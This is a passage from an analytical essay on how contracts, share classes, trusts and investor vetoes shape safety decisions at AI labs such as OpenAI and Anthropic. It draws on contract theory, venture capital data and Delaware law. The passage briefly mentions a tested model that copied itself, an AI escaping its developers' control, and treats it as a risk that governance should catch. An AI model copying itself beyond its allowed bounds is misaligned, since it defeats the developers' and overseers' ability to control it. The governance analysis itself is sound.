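These theories assume that the power plant can't list the impurities that might matter one day, but can predict that the mine will exploit the gap and roughly what that will cost. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, discusses a tension of this kind in the standard approach. The same year, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole turned it into an objection, arguing that if the parties can predict their possible gains and losses, it needn't matter that they can't describe the events in advance. They can agree on a procedure to use once the event has happened. Each side then describes the options and reports what they are worth, the other side may challenge the report, and penalties make lying unprofitable. Under the right conditions this works as well as a complete contract, and nobody needs a residual right of control.

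In a 2008 reply, Hart and Moore gave a different reason why the form of a contract matters. They argued that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to, and that someone who gets less feels cheated and does the work badly in ways no court could verify. A lab that resents a delay, for example, could run every required test and put no thought into any of them. A flexible contract gives people more outcomes to feel cheated about, so a simple one with few options can be better even if it sometimes produces the wrong decision.

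This reply changes the assumptions more than it refutes the objection. A more serious weakness for safety clauses is that Maskin and Tirole's procedure relies on the parties to report what each option is worth to them, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never signed the contract.

### A release decision in numbers

In an invented example, a lab has finished a model and must choose between deploying it now and delaying it for more work. Deploying brings a profit of 100 and delaying brings 40, in, say, millions of dollars. Deploying a dangerous model also does harm of 150, while deploying a safe model or delaying either one does none. If everyone's gains and losses count, the lab should delay a dangerous model (40 is better than 100 − 150 = −50) and deploy a safe one (100 is better than 40).

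Suppose that one model in five is dangerous and that the investor receives all the profit. A mission-holder, such as a nonprofit board or a trust, exists to protect the lab's safety mission. It gains nothing from a release and may be blamed for one, so it always delays. The contract can let either of them decide whether to release a model, or it can let the investor decide unless a test shows that the model is dangerous, in which case the mission-holder decides. Assume for now that the test is perfect and that nobody can pay anyone to change a decision.

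| Who decides | Dangerous model | Safe model | Average total | Investor's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | Deploys: −50 | Deploys: 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Mission-holder | Delays: 40 | Delays: 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Investor, or mission-holder if the test shows danger | Delays: 40 | Deploys: 100 | 88 | 88 |

The investor does better than the mission-holder here only because most models are safe. If more than two in five were dangerous, the mission-holder would do better. Shifting control beats both as long as some models are dangerous and some are safe.

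The deal happens only if the investor's return, shown in the last column, covers the cost of building the model. If that cost is 80, the investor would not pay for the model under mission-holder control, which would return only 40. It would accept shifting control, which would give it a profit of 8. It would prefer full control, for a profit of 20, but the average total would then be 70, so the project would lose 10 overall even though the investor gained.

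Real tests are sometimes wrong. Missing a dangerous model reduces the payoff by 90 (from 40 to −50), and a false alarm reduces it by 60. With a test that misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, shifting control still yields about 78 on average. If the same test flagged more than about 26% of safe models, the parties would do better to leave the investor in charge. A safety clause with a poor test can therefore be worse than no clause, even when all the harm is counted.

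### Buying the mission-holder's consent

Suppose now that the parties can pay each other and, first, that the mission-holder bears all the harm itself. When a model is dangerous, the investor would gain 60 from deploying it (100 instead of 40), so the investor will offer at most 60 for permission. The mission-holder would lose 150 and refuses. When a model is safe, the mission-holder can sell its permission for a price between 0 and 60, and the lab deploys. Both decisions are right, and the average total rises from 40 to 88.

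The investor may still not fund the project. If the two split the gain evenly, the investor pays 30 for each safe release and its return averages 64, less than the 80 it put in. This is the hold-up problem again, and a reason to prefer control that shifts only when a test shows danger.

If the mission-holder bears only 30 of the harm and the public bears the other 120, the mission-holder will now accept anything above 30 to allow the release of a dangerous model, and the investor will pay up to 60. At a price of 45, each of them is 15 better off than under a delay, but the public is 120 worse off. The combined result for all three falls from a gain of 40 to a loss of 50.

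If the investor had control instead, the company would still release the dangerous model, because the mission-holder would pay at most 30 for a delay and the investor would want at least 60. Control determines only whether the mission-holder gets paid. All three arrangements in the table now average 70, the same as investor control without bargaining.

Bargaining between two parties produces good decisions only if they bear the consequences. The public would pay more than 60 to prevent a loss of 120, but millions of strangers can't organize an offer, and most wouldn't know there was a release to stop. In this example, a mission-holder holds out only if it feels at least 60 of the harm, or 40% of the total.

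The payment needn't look like a bribe. The investor could fund safety research, provide computing power, or give a nonprofit parent a larger stake in the company. A mission-holder might accept in good faith, believing the payment will do more good than the delay would.

"Bears" can also mean "cares about". A trustee who minds harm to strangers as much as harm to herself counts the full 150, so a payment of 60 won't sway her. The choice of trustees therefore matters a great deal, as do limits on what they may accept. Anthropic intends its trustees to have no financial stake, which would rule out the most obvious kind of payment but wouldn't make anyone care more about strangers.

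Contract terms could make the parties account for outsiders' losses. If the investor had to pay for more than 60 of the harm, it would choose to delay a dangerous model without anyone's veto. A contract could also require the consent of someone who represents the public before the parties waive a safety term. But the investor and the lab would have to agree to these terms, and both do better without them. *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) drew lessons from the turmoil at OpenAI and concluded that corporate innovations "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks" (quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023). The arithmetic supports that conclusion wherever most of the harm falls on people outside the deal.

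### Having the right to decide and actually deciding

The example also assumes that the mission-holder knows when a model is dangerous. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their theory, the difference comes from information. A superior who knows little about a subordinate's proposal will usually approve it for fear of choosing something worse, which gives the subordinate real authority.

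They let a principal (here, a safety board) learn the facts with probability *E* and an agent (the lab's staff) learn them with probability *e*. If the board learns the facts, it picks its favorite option, worth *B*. If only the staff do, the board accepts their recommendation. That is worth *αB* to the board on average, where *α* measures how far the two sides want the same thing. Leaving out the cost of learning the facts, the board can expect

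*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Suppose the board studies one release in five closely enough to judge it, and the staff understand nine in ten. The staff's recommendation then settles 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of releases, although the board has the formal right to reject any of them. If *α* is one half, the board gets 56% of what it would get by always choosing well. Studying three releases in five would raise that to 78%, if the staff kept working as hard.

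Aghion and Tirole assume that the staff's favorite option is, on average, better for the board than doing nothing, so the board in their model approves proposals it doesn't understand. This assumption isn't always true of AI releases. In the numerical example, a board that weighed all the profit and harm but had no test results would compare an average of 70 from releasing with 40 from delaying. It would approve every model, including the one in five that are dangerous. If it thought that half of all models were dangerous, it would refuse every one.

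Overload and urgency weaken the formal decision-maker. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who first see an annual report when it arrives for approval usually have to accept it. A safety board that gets a 200-page test report the night before a launch is in the same position. Requiring several bodies to agree before they can intervene has a similar effect. To give a board real authority, a contract could require the outside tester to report directly to the board, pay for the board's own technical staff, and prohibit a launch until the board has had the results for two weeks.

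Close supervision can also leave the board less informed. Staff who expect the board to overrule them have less reason to gather information, and if their aims differ enough from the board's, they may pass on less of it. Engineers who have watched every worrying result delay a launch might stop looking for such results, which is another reason to use an outside tester.

### How venture capital contracts divide control

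Real contracts give some support to Aghion and Bolton's idea. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003) examines 213 investments that 14 US venture capital firms made in 119 young companies between 1986 and 1999. The firms supplied the contracts and often their internal analyses. Kaplan and Stromberg recorded who was entitled to the money, the votes and the board seats, and which events would change that.

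They found that the parties divided these rights separately. The venture capitalists typically had a claim to about half of the company's value, founders to about 30%, and employees and others to the rest. Venture capitalists held a majority of the votes in 53% of the financing rounds if the founders met all their targets, and in 69% if they met none. But venture capitalists had a board majority in only 25% of rounds, and founders in 14%. In the other 61%, directors both sides agreed on had the deciding votes.

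Voting control could also change hands in 18% of rounds, depending on later events. One contract gave the investors voting control if earnings fell below a set level, and another gave them three more board seats if the company's net worth fell below a set level. A third gave them a board majority if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. Some founders' shares and some of the investors' money depended on technical milestones, such as a patent, a clinical test or FDA approval. About 73% of rounds had some term that depended on later events, or 53% excluding terms that took shares from founders who left.

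The sample isn't random. Kaplan and Stromberg already had relationships with the 14 firms, which they think were probably better than average, and their data cover 59% of the companies' financing rounds. They described the contracts but did not measure whether shifting control led to better decisions. Still, the study is strong evidence that investors and founders can write contracts in which control depends on a verifiable event, and that they often do.

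The contracts mostly shift control in the wrong direction for safety. Venture capitalists gain control when a company does badly and give most of it up when it does very well. In Yerramilli's (2011) theory, the best arrangement is either this one or investor control throughout. A safety clause must take control from investors when a model turns out to be dangerous. That may be when the company's prospects look best, because an ability to find software flaws is valuable to both customers and criminals.

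Founders rarely lose control after a success. Hart suggests that if they did, they would have less reason to work for success and might even falsify the accounts to make a good year look bad. A lab that would lose control over a release after a bad test result likewise has a motive to make the result look good.

Investors also got more control where they took more risk. Companies without revenue were almost 30% more likely to be under the investors' voting control, and founders who had already built a successful company kept more control. A lab's ability to keep control may therefore depend on how much investors want to invest in it. That would fit Anthropic's sale of nonvoting shares to Amazon and Google, and it suggests that the same lab would have to give up more control in a bad year.

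### What the parties can still fix in advance

Tallarita argues that no contract can specify how a board should balance business against social goals in a particular situation, or how to judge the character of its next member. He accepts that a contract could prohibit certain transactions, such as licensing assets to for-profit firms or granting stock options to executives. But he thinks a lab with too many such rules couldn't compete, and that some might be invalid. The board will therefore keep wide discretion, and the mission will depend on who sits on it.

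His point about competition is persuasive. A ban on licensing to for-profit firms would have ruled out OpenAI's 2019 license to Microsoft, and probably the $1 billion that came with it. His legal point is weaker than when he made it in March 2024, because that summer Delaware added section 122(18) to its corporation statute. The section lets a company promise its stockholders that it won't take specified actions, or won't take them without someone's approval.

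Control rights are unnecessary if a test reliably identifies dangerous models and the right response is always to delay, because the contract can simply require a delay. In the numerical example, this requirement produces the same average of 88 as giving the decision to a mission-holder, and it doesn't depend on anyone's character. The investor and the lab can still agree to waive the requirement, so it is no better protected than the mission-holder's control against a bargain at the public's expense.

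The parties can fix a decision in advance if they can describe the action now and the right choice either is nearly always the same or depends on a fact that an outsider can check. Many safety decisions partly meet these conditions.

| Subject | What the contract can fix | What someone must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The tester, its access and a minimum number of weeks | Whether a strange result needs more tests |
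| Release | No release after a failed test | What to do about a danger that the test doesn't measure |
| Safety research | A minimum share of computing power | Which research to do |
| Security | Named safeguards and a yearly audit | How to respond to a new kind of attack |
| Directors | Who appoints them, and a ban on their owning shares | Whether a candidate has good judgment |
| Chief executive | Who can dismiss one, and by what vote | Whether to do it |

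The middle column is longer than Tallarita's two examples suggest, and a lab could accept most of it and still compete. But he is right about the last column, which includes the decisions likely to matter most in a crisis.

OpenAI and Anthropic both leave decisions that a contract cannot foresee to people whom the legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter call "self-appointed mission guardians", according to Governance Intelligence. Investors supply the money, and the guardians decide how much profit to give up for the mission. Fried and Reiter compare this with the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the company's social mission and choose its own successors, but the relationship later broke down. Fried and Reiter warn regulators not to count on most firms to install guardians voluntarily, at least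 without a "kill switch", according to Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry’s risk*. Investors who held such a switch could use it when a guardian blocked a profitable but dangerous release.

A contract can at least require someone outside the product team to review unforeseen dangers. For the model that copied itself, one sentence would have been enough: if the tester reports a serious risk that the contract doesn't cover, the lab may not release the model until the directors who own no shares have read the report and voted to allow it.

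## Vetoes, votes and funding conditions in actual AI deals

When directors who own no shares vote for caution, an investor can still block their decision or make it too expensive if its rights under another document allow it. OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft are the best-documented example.

### A promise to assist and a veto over mergers

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The aim was to avoid a race that left no time for precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. The promise was never strong, because OpenAI left the details to later agreements and would have judged for itself which projects qualified.

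A year later, OpenAI gave Microsoft approval rights that could have blocked the most complete way of keeping that commitment. According to GeekWire's description of an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, Microsoft's $1 billion bought it the right to approve or reject "Major Decisions". Merging or dissolving the company counted as one, as did restructuring it or paying out money to the partners. Such decisions needed the approval of limited partners (the investors in OpenAI's for-profit partnership) who had contributed a majority of the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85%.

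If $1 billion was 85% of the capital, the total was about $1.18 billion, and the other partners had put in about $176 million. They could approve a decision without Microsoft only if they had contributed more than Microsoft had. To reach that point, they would have had to add over $824 million, nearly five times what they had already invested, even if Microsoft added nothing more.

Even then, Microsoft could have restored its veto with one small ally. If the others had contributed $1.1 billion, a majority of the $2.1 billion total would have been anything above $1.05 billion, so the support of a partner with $50 million would have been enough. Microsoft also invested another $2 billion in 2021. If the same rule covered that money, the others would have needed to contribute more than $3 billion to outvote Microsoft.

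OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to assist a safer project by merging with it, or by dissolving the partnership so that its researchers could join it. It could probably have stopped competing without that consent by canceling a training run, since nothing like that is among the Major Decisions that GeekWire lists.

Microsoft would have had good reasons to refuse a merger. Its first $1 billion investment entitled it to as much as $20 billion in profits, according to the court in *Musk v. Altman*. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, had also cited Google's progress in AI as a reason to invest. In 2019 the project closest to AGI could easily have been Google's DeepMind, in which case OpenAI would have been asking Microsoft to approve a merger into the rival Microsoft was trying to catch. The notice that ranked OpenAI's mission above profit wouldn't have helped much, because it described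 OpenAI's duties, not how an investor had to use its approval right.

OpenAI isn't known to have tried to invoke the assist promise, so the conflict apparently was never tested. An exception in the partnership agreement would have removed the conflict by letting the nonprofit's board approve a merger under that promise without the investors. Competition regulators might still have objected, because one leading lab would have been agreeing to stop competing with another.

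### The crisis of November 2023

Microsoft's approval right did not help it when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote in choosing its members. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Satya Nadella and Scott the news 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard it. Microsoft then exercised real authority by helping to reverse a decision that it had no right to make or block.

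By Saturday evening, Microsoft had papers ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which it could register on Monday morning. On Sunday night, Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. He later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had put the cost of absorbing the OpenAI team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they had been promised but not yet earned. That is about $32 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees.

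Employees who leave a start-up usually forfeit their unvested shares, which gives them a strong reason to stay. Microsoft could make up for that loss. It also had the computers and a license to OpenAI's existing technology, so it mainly lacked the staff. The directors could lawfully have refused to reinstate Altman, but most of the company's employees might then have left.

Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes his return to both an employee revolt and pressure from investors, and notes that the exact dynamics remain contested. Microsoft's offer was therefore not the only cause. Before Nadella made it public, many employees had told Altman that they would resign, but the offer made their threat far more believable.

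Like Nadella, other Microsoft executives objected to candidates for the new board. Scott gave one of them a "Strong strong no". GeekWire calls this something close to "a shadow veto", and none of the people they rejected joined the board. But Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought it "too risky" to let Altman's future depend on Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Summers joined anyway. Altman asked Microsoft about the proposed board, "can you guys live with it?", which fits strong influence better than a veto.

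The UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reached a similar view. It began examining the partnership in December 2023 and concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained de facto control. Material influence is the lowest of the three levels of control in UK merger law. In September 2024, the CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff at Inflection, another AI company, as a merger, though it cleared the deal. The CMA could well have investigated if Microsoft had hired OpenAI's staff too, but merger reviews take months and OpenAI's board gave way in four days.

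A lab could ask each investor to promise not to hire the lab's staff for a year after its board dismisses an executive. This clause would address the actual source of Microsoft's power, but it might not be enforceable. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, where courts have refused to enforce some broad no-hire clauses between companies.

### Money that depends on a decision

In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. Under its announced terms, the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by the end of the year. The restructuring was a Major Decision, so OpenAI first needed approval from Microsoft, which had "Zero voting rights", according to its executive Michael Wetter. Microsoft's approval right, which came with its $1 billion investment in 2019, therefore gave it a say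 over whether OpenAI would receive the other $20 billion.

The deadline put pressure on OpenAI. In September 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft gave themselves 45 days to agree on final terms. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A lower valuation presumably favored Microsoft, because its capped claims on profit would convert into a larger share of the new company. The companies settled on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, which SoftBank's money diluted to 27%. That stake was worth $135 billion at the $500 billion valuation implied by the deal. OpenAI also committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new cloud work.

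The nonprofit's directors had to decide whether to give up the old structure, including its profit caps, knowing that a delay past December could cost the company $20 billion. Losing the caps may not have mattered much. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in 2019 that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she wasn't sure it was "terribly constraining".

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could also obstruct the restructuring, and they used that power to obtain safety promises. The terms Microsoft is known to have obtained are mostly commercial. A right to block a restructuring can therefore serve safety or defeat it, depending on who holds the right.

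Funding conditions don't have to be in writing. Murati testified that in 2022 Altman told her OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to keep receiving Microsoft's investments, the next of which might be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales and marketing team in response. Her account is only secondhand evidence of what Microsoft demanded, but it shows what OpenAI's managers believed. An executive who wanted to delay a product for more testing would have had to justify putting that investment at risk.

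The Information had reported two conditions for Amazon's 2026 investment in OpenAI, a stock market listing and AGI. The visible text of Amazon's letter confirms the listing but not AGI. The letter requires a public filing, so OpenAI's confidential filing of June 2026 would not have been enough to make the money due.

The listing condition gives OpenAI a strong reason to go public, whether or not Amazon has a vote on the listing. If OpenAI's directors came to think that a listing would harm the mission, turning it down could mean losing up to $35 billion, unless some other event released the money.

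Anthropic's suppliers also attached conditions to their funding, and the company's November 2026 stock market listing removed some of them. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Google had agreed to provide up to another $20 billion subject to conditions, and the chipmaker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips. At the listing, Google paid $10 billion and AMD paid $2.5 billion, and their later commitments fell by the same amounts, so Anthropic received $12.5 billion without having to meet the remaining conditions.

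Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a simultaneous private share sale. It owes about $70.7 billion under existing contracts in the year from September 30, so at that rate the new money would cover its commitments for about 20 months, even if the company earned nothing. A lab in that position can delay a model without worrying about an investor's next payment. But Anthropic's commitments total roughly $900 billion over a longer period, nearly all for computing, and delaying a model doesn't reduce them. Zinner points out that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any of them has pressured Anthropic.

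### Anthropic's investors without votes

Anthropic's five classes of stock separate investment from voting power much more thoroughly than OpenAI's partnership did. The table is based on the description in Anthropic's registration statement.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
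| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all in Class N shares. Nvidia, Microsoft, Broadcom and the other companies in the private sale also got Class N shares. These shares give none of the companies anything like Microsoft's 2019 veto.

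The voting restriction generally ends when the holder sells to an unrelated buyer, because Class N shares then convert to Class A. If Google sold its stake to a hedge fund, the fund could vote, but it couldn't win a general vote against the founders because all Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the votes.

Outside shareholders could decide a vote at Anthropic if its founders disagreed. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the founders' votes generally follow the Class A vote when a majority of the remaining founders can't agree on how to cast them. If six founders split three to three, the other shareholders would decide.

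An investor without votes may still have influence by contract. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained, to varying degrees, shares of revenue, consultation rights, some control rights and some exclusivity. The labs had also agreed to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. A lab that depends on one supplier's computers has reason to listen to that supplier, even if the supplier's shares carry no votes.

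Competition law may explain the missing votes just as well as safety does. The CMA can examine voting stakes of 15% or more, and Google's contract with Anthropic capped its ownership at 15% and gave it no board seat. In November 2024, the CMA found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Two months earlier, it had closed its inquiry into Amazon because Anthropic's UK business was too small, so it did not have to decide whether Amazon had influence. An investor that accepts weak rights to avoid merger reviews might want stronger ones if the law changed.

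### The trust and those who can overrule it

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. According to Popular AI, the registration statement gives them no authority over daily management or strategy.

The charter in force before Anthropic's listing entitled the trust to advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). This right is narrower than the power described in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German, which presents the trust as able to block major decisions. A trustee who objected to a transfer would presumably have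 had to persuade the directors to stop it.

The trust's majority has also been weaker in practice than on paper. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May, which left three trust directors and three others. The charter let the chief executive break a tie. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

Earlier charters contained a stronger check on the trust. Matters listed in a secret agreement needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the preferred shareholders, who were investors. With three of five seats (60%) or four of seven (57%), the trust's directors would have fallen just short and needed either one more vote or approval from the investors' director. The September 2026 charter no longer had this rule, though loops thinks a separate agreement probably still gave the investors' director some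 powers.

Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust also disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The pre-listing charter had no such provision, so loops inferred that it had to be in the then-unpublished trust agreement. Shareholders were later asked to approve the founders' special voting share, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Mowshowitz read the October filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree.

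This arrangement does not give Amazon and Google the override, which is an improvement if investors are the main danger. But founders and employees also own large amounts of stock, and at OpenAI a founder and the employees together defeated the board in 2023. Anthropic's structure gives the same kind of alliance a formal way to overrule the trust. On the other hand, Anthropic's staff may well care more about safety than its investors do, and the override might be needed to correct a terrible mistake by the trust.

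Once most of Anthropic's founders have left and their special share has ended, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. An outside shareholder would then need several elections to replace the directors chosen by general vote. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

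### The OpenAI Foundation's powers

OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has a broader appointment right than Anthropic's trust. Since the October 2025 restructuring, it can appoint every director of the new corporation and remove any of them at any time. Its safety committee can also order the company to halt the release of a model. The power to choose the whole board gives the Foundation formal control, although it holds only a minority of the shares and GeekWire describes it as "a minority shareholder in the company it had once controlled".

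The Foundation has two weaknesses as a check on the company. Almost the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, so the Foundation's directors would mostly have been supervising themselves. The Foundation also received about 26% of the company, worth some $130 billion at the time. That stake can fund its mission, but a long delay that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost it $13 billion. Anthropic's trustees don't face this conflict because they are supposed to have no financial stake. However, the Foundation's safety committee can stop a particular release without replacing any directors, which Anthropic's trustees can't do.

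### How much power a Delaware board can sign away

Microsoft's 2019 veto was in a limited partnership agreement, and Delaware law lets partners divide control largely as they like. OpenAI's main business is now a corporation, like Anthropic. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute puts a corporation's business under its board's direction unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. The charter can give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, so the trust's right to elect directors at Anthropic has a secure legal basis. Promises that a board makes by contract have been more controversial.

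The leading case concerns Moelis & Company, an investment bank. When it went public in 2014, it agreed not to take 18 kinds of action without the approval of its founder, Ken Moelis. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023. In February 2024, Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery held that these approval rights were invalid because they covered nearly everything a board does. He also struck down some of the terms that gave the founder influence over the board's membership, such as a duty to recommend his candidates, but upheld his right to name candidates. Laster noted that the company could have put much of this arrangement in its charter.

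Lawyers worried that the ruling would upset many ordinary investor agreements, and Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18). It took effect in August 2024 but did not apply to lawsuits already under way. In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the pension fund had sued too late. The court treated the agreement as voidable because the company could lawfully have adopted such terms in another way, so a challenger could lose its claim by waiting. It did not decide whether the approval rights had violated section 141(a), but that matters little for new agreements because section 122(18) now governs them.

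Under that section, a corporation can promise to obtain someone's consent even if that person isn't a stockholder. The statute therefore permits a lab to promise an investor that it won't release a model without the consent of an outside safety institute. It also permits the lab to promise that it won't delay a model for more than a month without the investor's consent.

Two legal limits on investors' contract rights give safety commitments some protection. Directors keep their fiduciary duties, so a court can still review their decision to sign a contract granting those rights or to carry it out. A company also can't be held to a contract term that conflicts with its corporate charter. California required OpenAI's charter to include a rule that safety decisions consider only the company's mission. If an investor had a contractual veto over safety delays and used it to protect revenue, OpenAI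 could argue that the veto is unenforceable because it conflicts with that rule.

The promise to assist a safer project has no such priority. It appears in the OpenAI charter, which is a published statement of principles, not the corporate charter the company files with Delaware.

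## Who can detect a breach, who can sue, and by when

A rule in a corporate charter or contract helps in court only if someone learns of the breach, has a right to sue over it, and sues in time. Breaches of safety clauses are easy to miss. A lab can see when an investor's payment hasn't arrived, but if the lab skips a test, nothing changes outside the company unless the model later does harm.

### Rights to look inside the company

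An investor's information rights usually cover finances. The venture capital association's model agreement gives large investors regular financial statements and a chance to inspect the company's books, but it lets the company withhold trade secrets. A lab could easily classify a report on whether its model can help make a weapon as a trade secret, so an investor who wants such reports has to ask for them specifically.

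Labs can also put conditions on investors' access to information. Sam Altman said in a declaration that OpenAI had told certain investors in its October 2024 funding round that it would end their access to confidential information if they made non-passive investments in its competitors. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) quotes his explanation that the rule prevented misuse of sensitive information. That commercial concern is reasonable, but investors active in several labs are also best placed to notice if one lab tests less than the others.

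A board observer attends directors' meetings without a vote. Deannah Templeton, a longtime Microsoft employee, was Microsoft's observer at OpenAI from November 2023 to July 2024. US antitrust law generally bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two large competing corporations, and Elon Musk argued in his suit against OpenAI that Templeton's role broke this rule. The judge rejected the claim because Templeton had left before Musk raised it. An investor that competes with a lab may still give up its observer seat rather than defend it. Observers also learn only what managers bring to the meeting, and companies usually keep the right to exclude them when the board discusses legal advice or a conflict of interest.

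Delaware law lets stockholders inspect some company records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Since an amendment in March 2025, this right has mostly covered formal records, including board minutes and the materials directors received. Stockholders usually could not obtain a test report that managers never sent to the board. A contract that requires the lab to give its directors every test report therefore makes those reports easier for stockholders to obtain.

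An audit right is stronger because the investor doesn't have to rely on the lab's own account. The contract can let an outside evaluator examine the model, the test logs and the release records. But evaluators normally sign confidentiality agreements with the lab. Unless the agreement permits disclosure to the investor, an evaluator who finds a breach may be unable to report it to the only party with a right to sue.

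### The safety board that Microsoft bypassed

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without first getting the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later told the newspaper it had found small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model after investigating further.

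OpenAI's own directors apparently learned of the test by accident. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote in 2025 that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about the test, which nobody had mentioned in the meeting. She also reported that Altman had told the directors the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. When director Helen Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one of the three.

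The Deployment Safety Board could refuse its approval, but it had no known way to enforce a refusal. Microsoft had the model and ran it on its own servers, so it could run the test without the board. OpenAI could have complained, threatened to withhold its next model, or sued if the approval requirement was in a contract. But it was about to receive $10 billion from Microsoft, and a lab in that position has little reason to accuse its investor of a breach over a small test that harmed nobody.

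There is good evidence that the test took place without prior approval, since Microsoft eventually confirmed the main point. The evidence that Microsoft broke a contract is much weaker, because neither company has published the terms that created the board. The approval requirement may have been only an internal policy that both companies followed by choice.

A technical control would have made the breach harder. For example, OpenAI could have kept the model on a system that required a key from the safety board before anyone outside the research teams could use it. A simpler measure would have been to require OpenAI to notify its outside directors of every test on real users.

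### DeepMind's ethics board

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised to create an ethics board. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that the companies had signed an agreement giving the board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Google did not disclose who sat on the board. According to The New York Times, it met only once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended, and by December both were backing OpenAI, a new rival to DeepMind.

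If the reported terms are accurate, the board had more formal power than the one at Microsoft and OpenAI. But that power applied to AGI, which DeepMind had not built, so the board had nothing to decide when Google let it lapse. It also had no known staff, budget or right to call its own meetings.

DeepMind's founders were the people most likely to object, but they had sold their shares and now worked for Google, so enforcing its promise to set up a board would have meant suing their employer. They tried to negotiate instead. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind a more independent legal structure, and that a panel of mostly Google executives would review its work. A seller who wants such a promise to last could give an outside body the right to enforce it, or keep some shares or technology until the buyer has set up the board.

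### Who may sue

A party to a contract can sue the other party for breaking it. In most AI deals the parties are the lab and the investor, and each may have commercial reasons to stay silent. Everyone else will find it much harder to establish standing, the right to bring a claim.

An outsider can sometimes sue as a third-party beneficiary, someone the parties intended their contract to benefit. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court required that the outsider would in fact benefit from the contract, that providing this benefit was a motivating purpose of the parties, and that allowing the outsider to sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. A promise to test models for dangerous abilities might well meet the purpose requirement. The last requirement is harder to meet, because few companies expect a contract to let millions of outsiders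 sue them.

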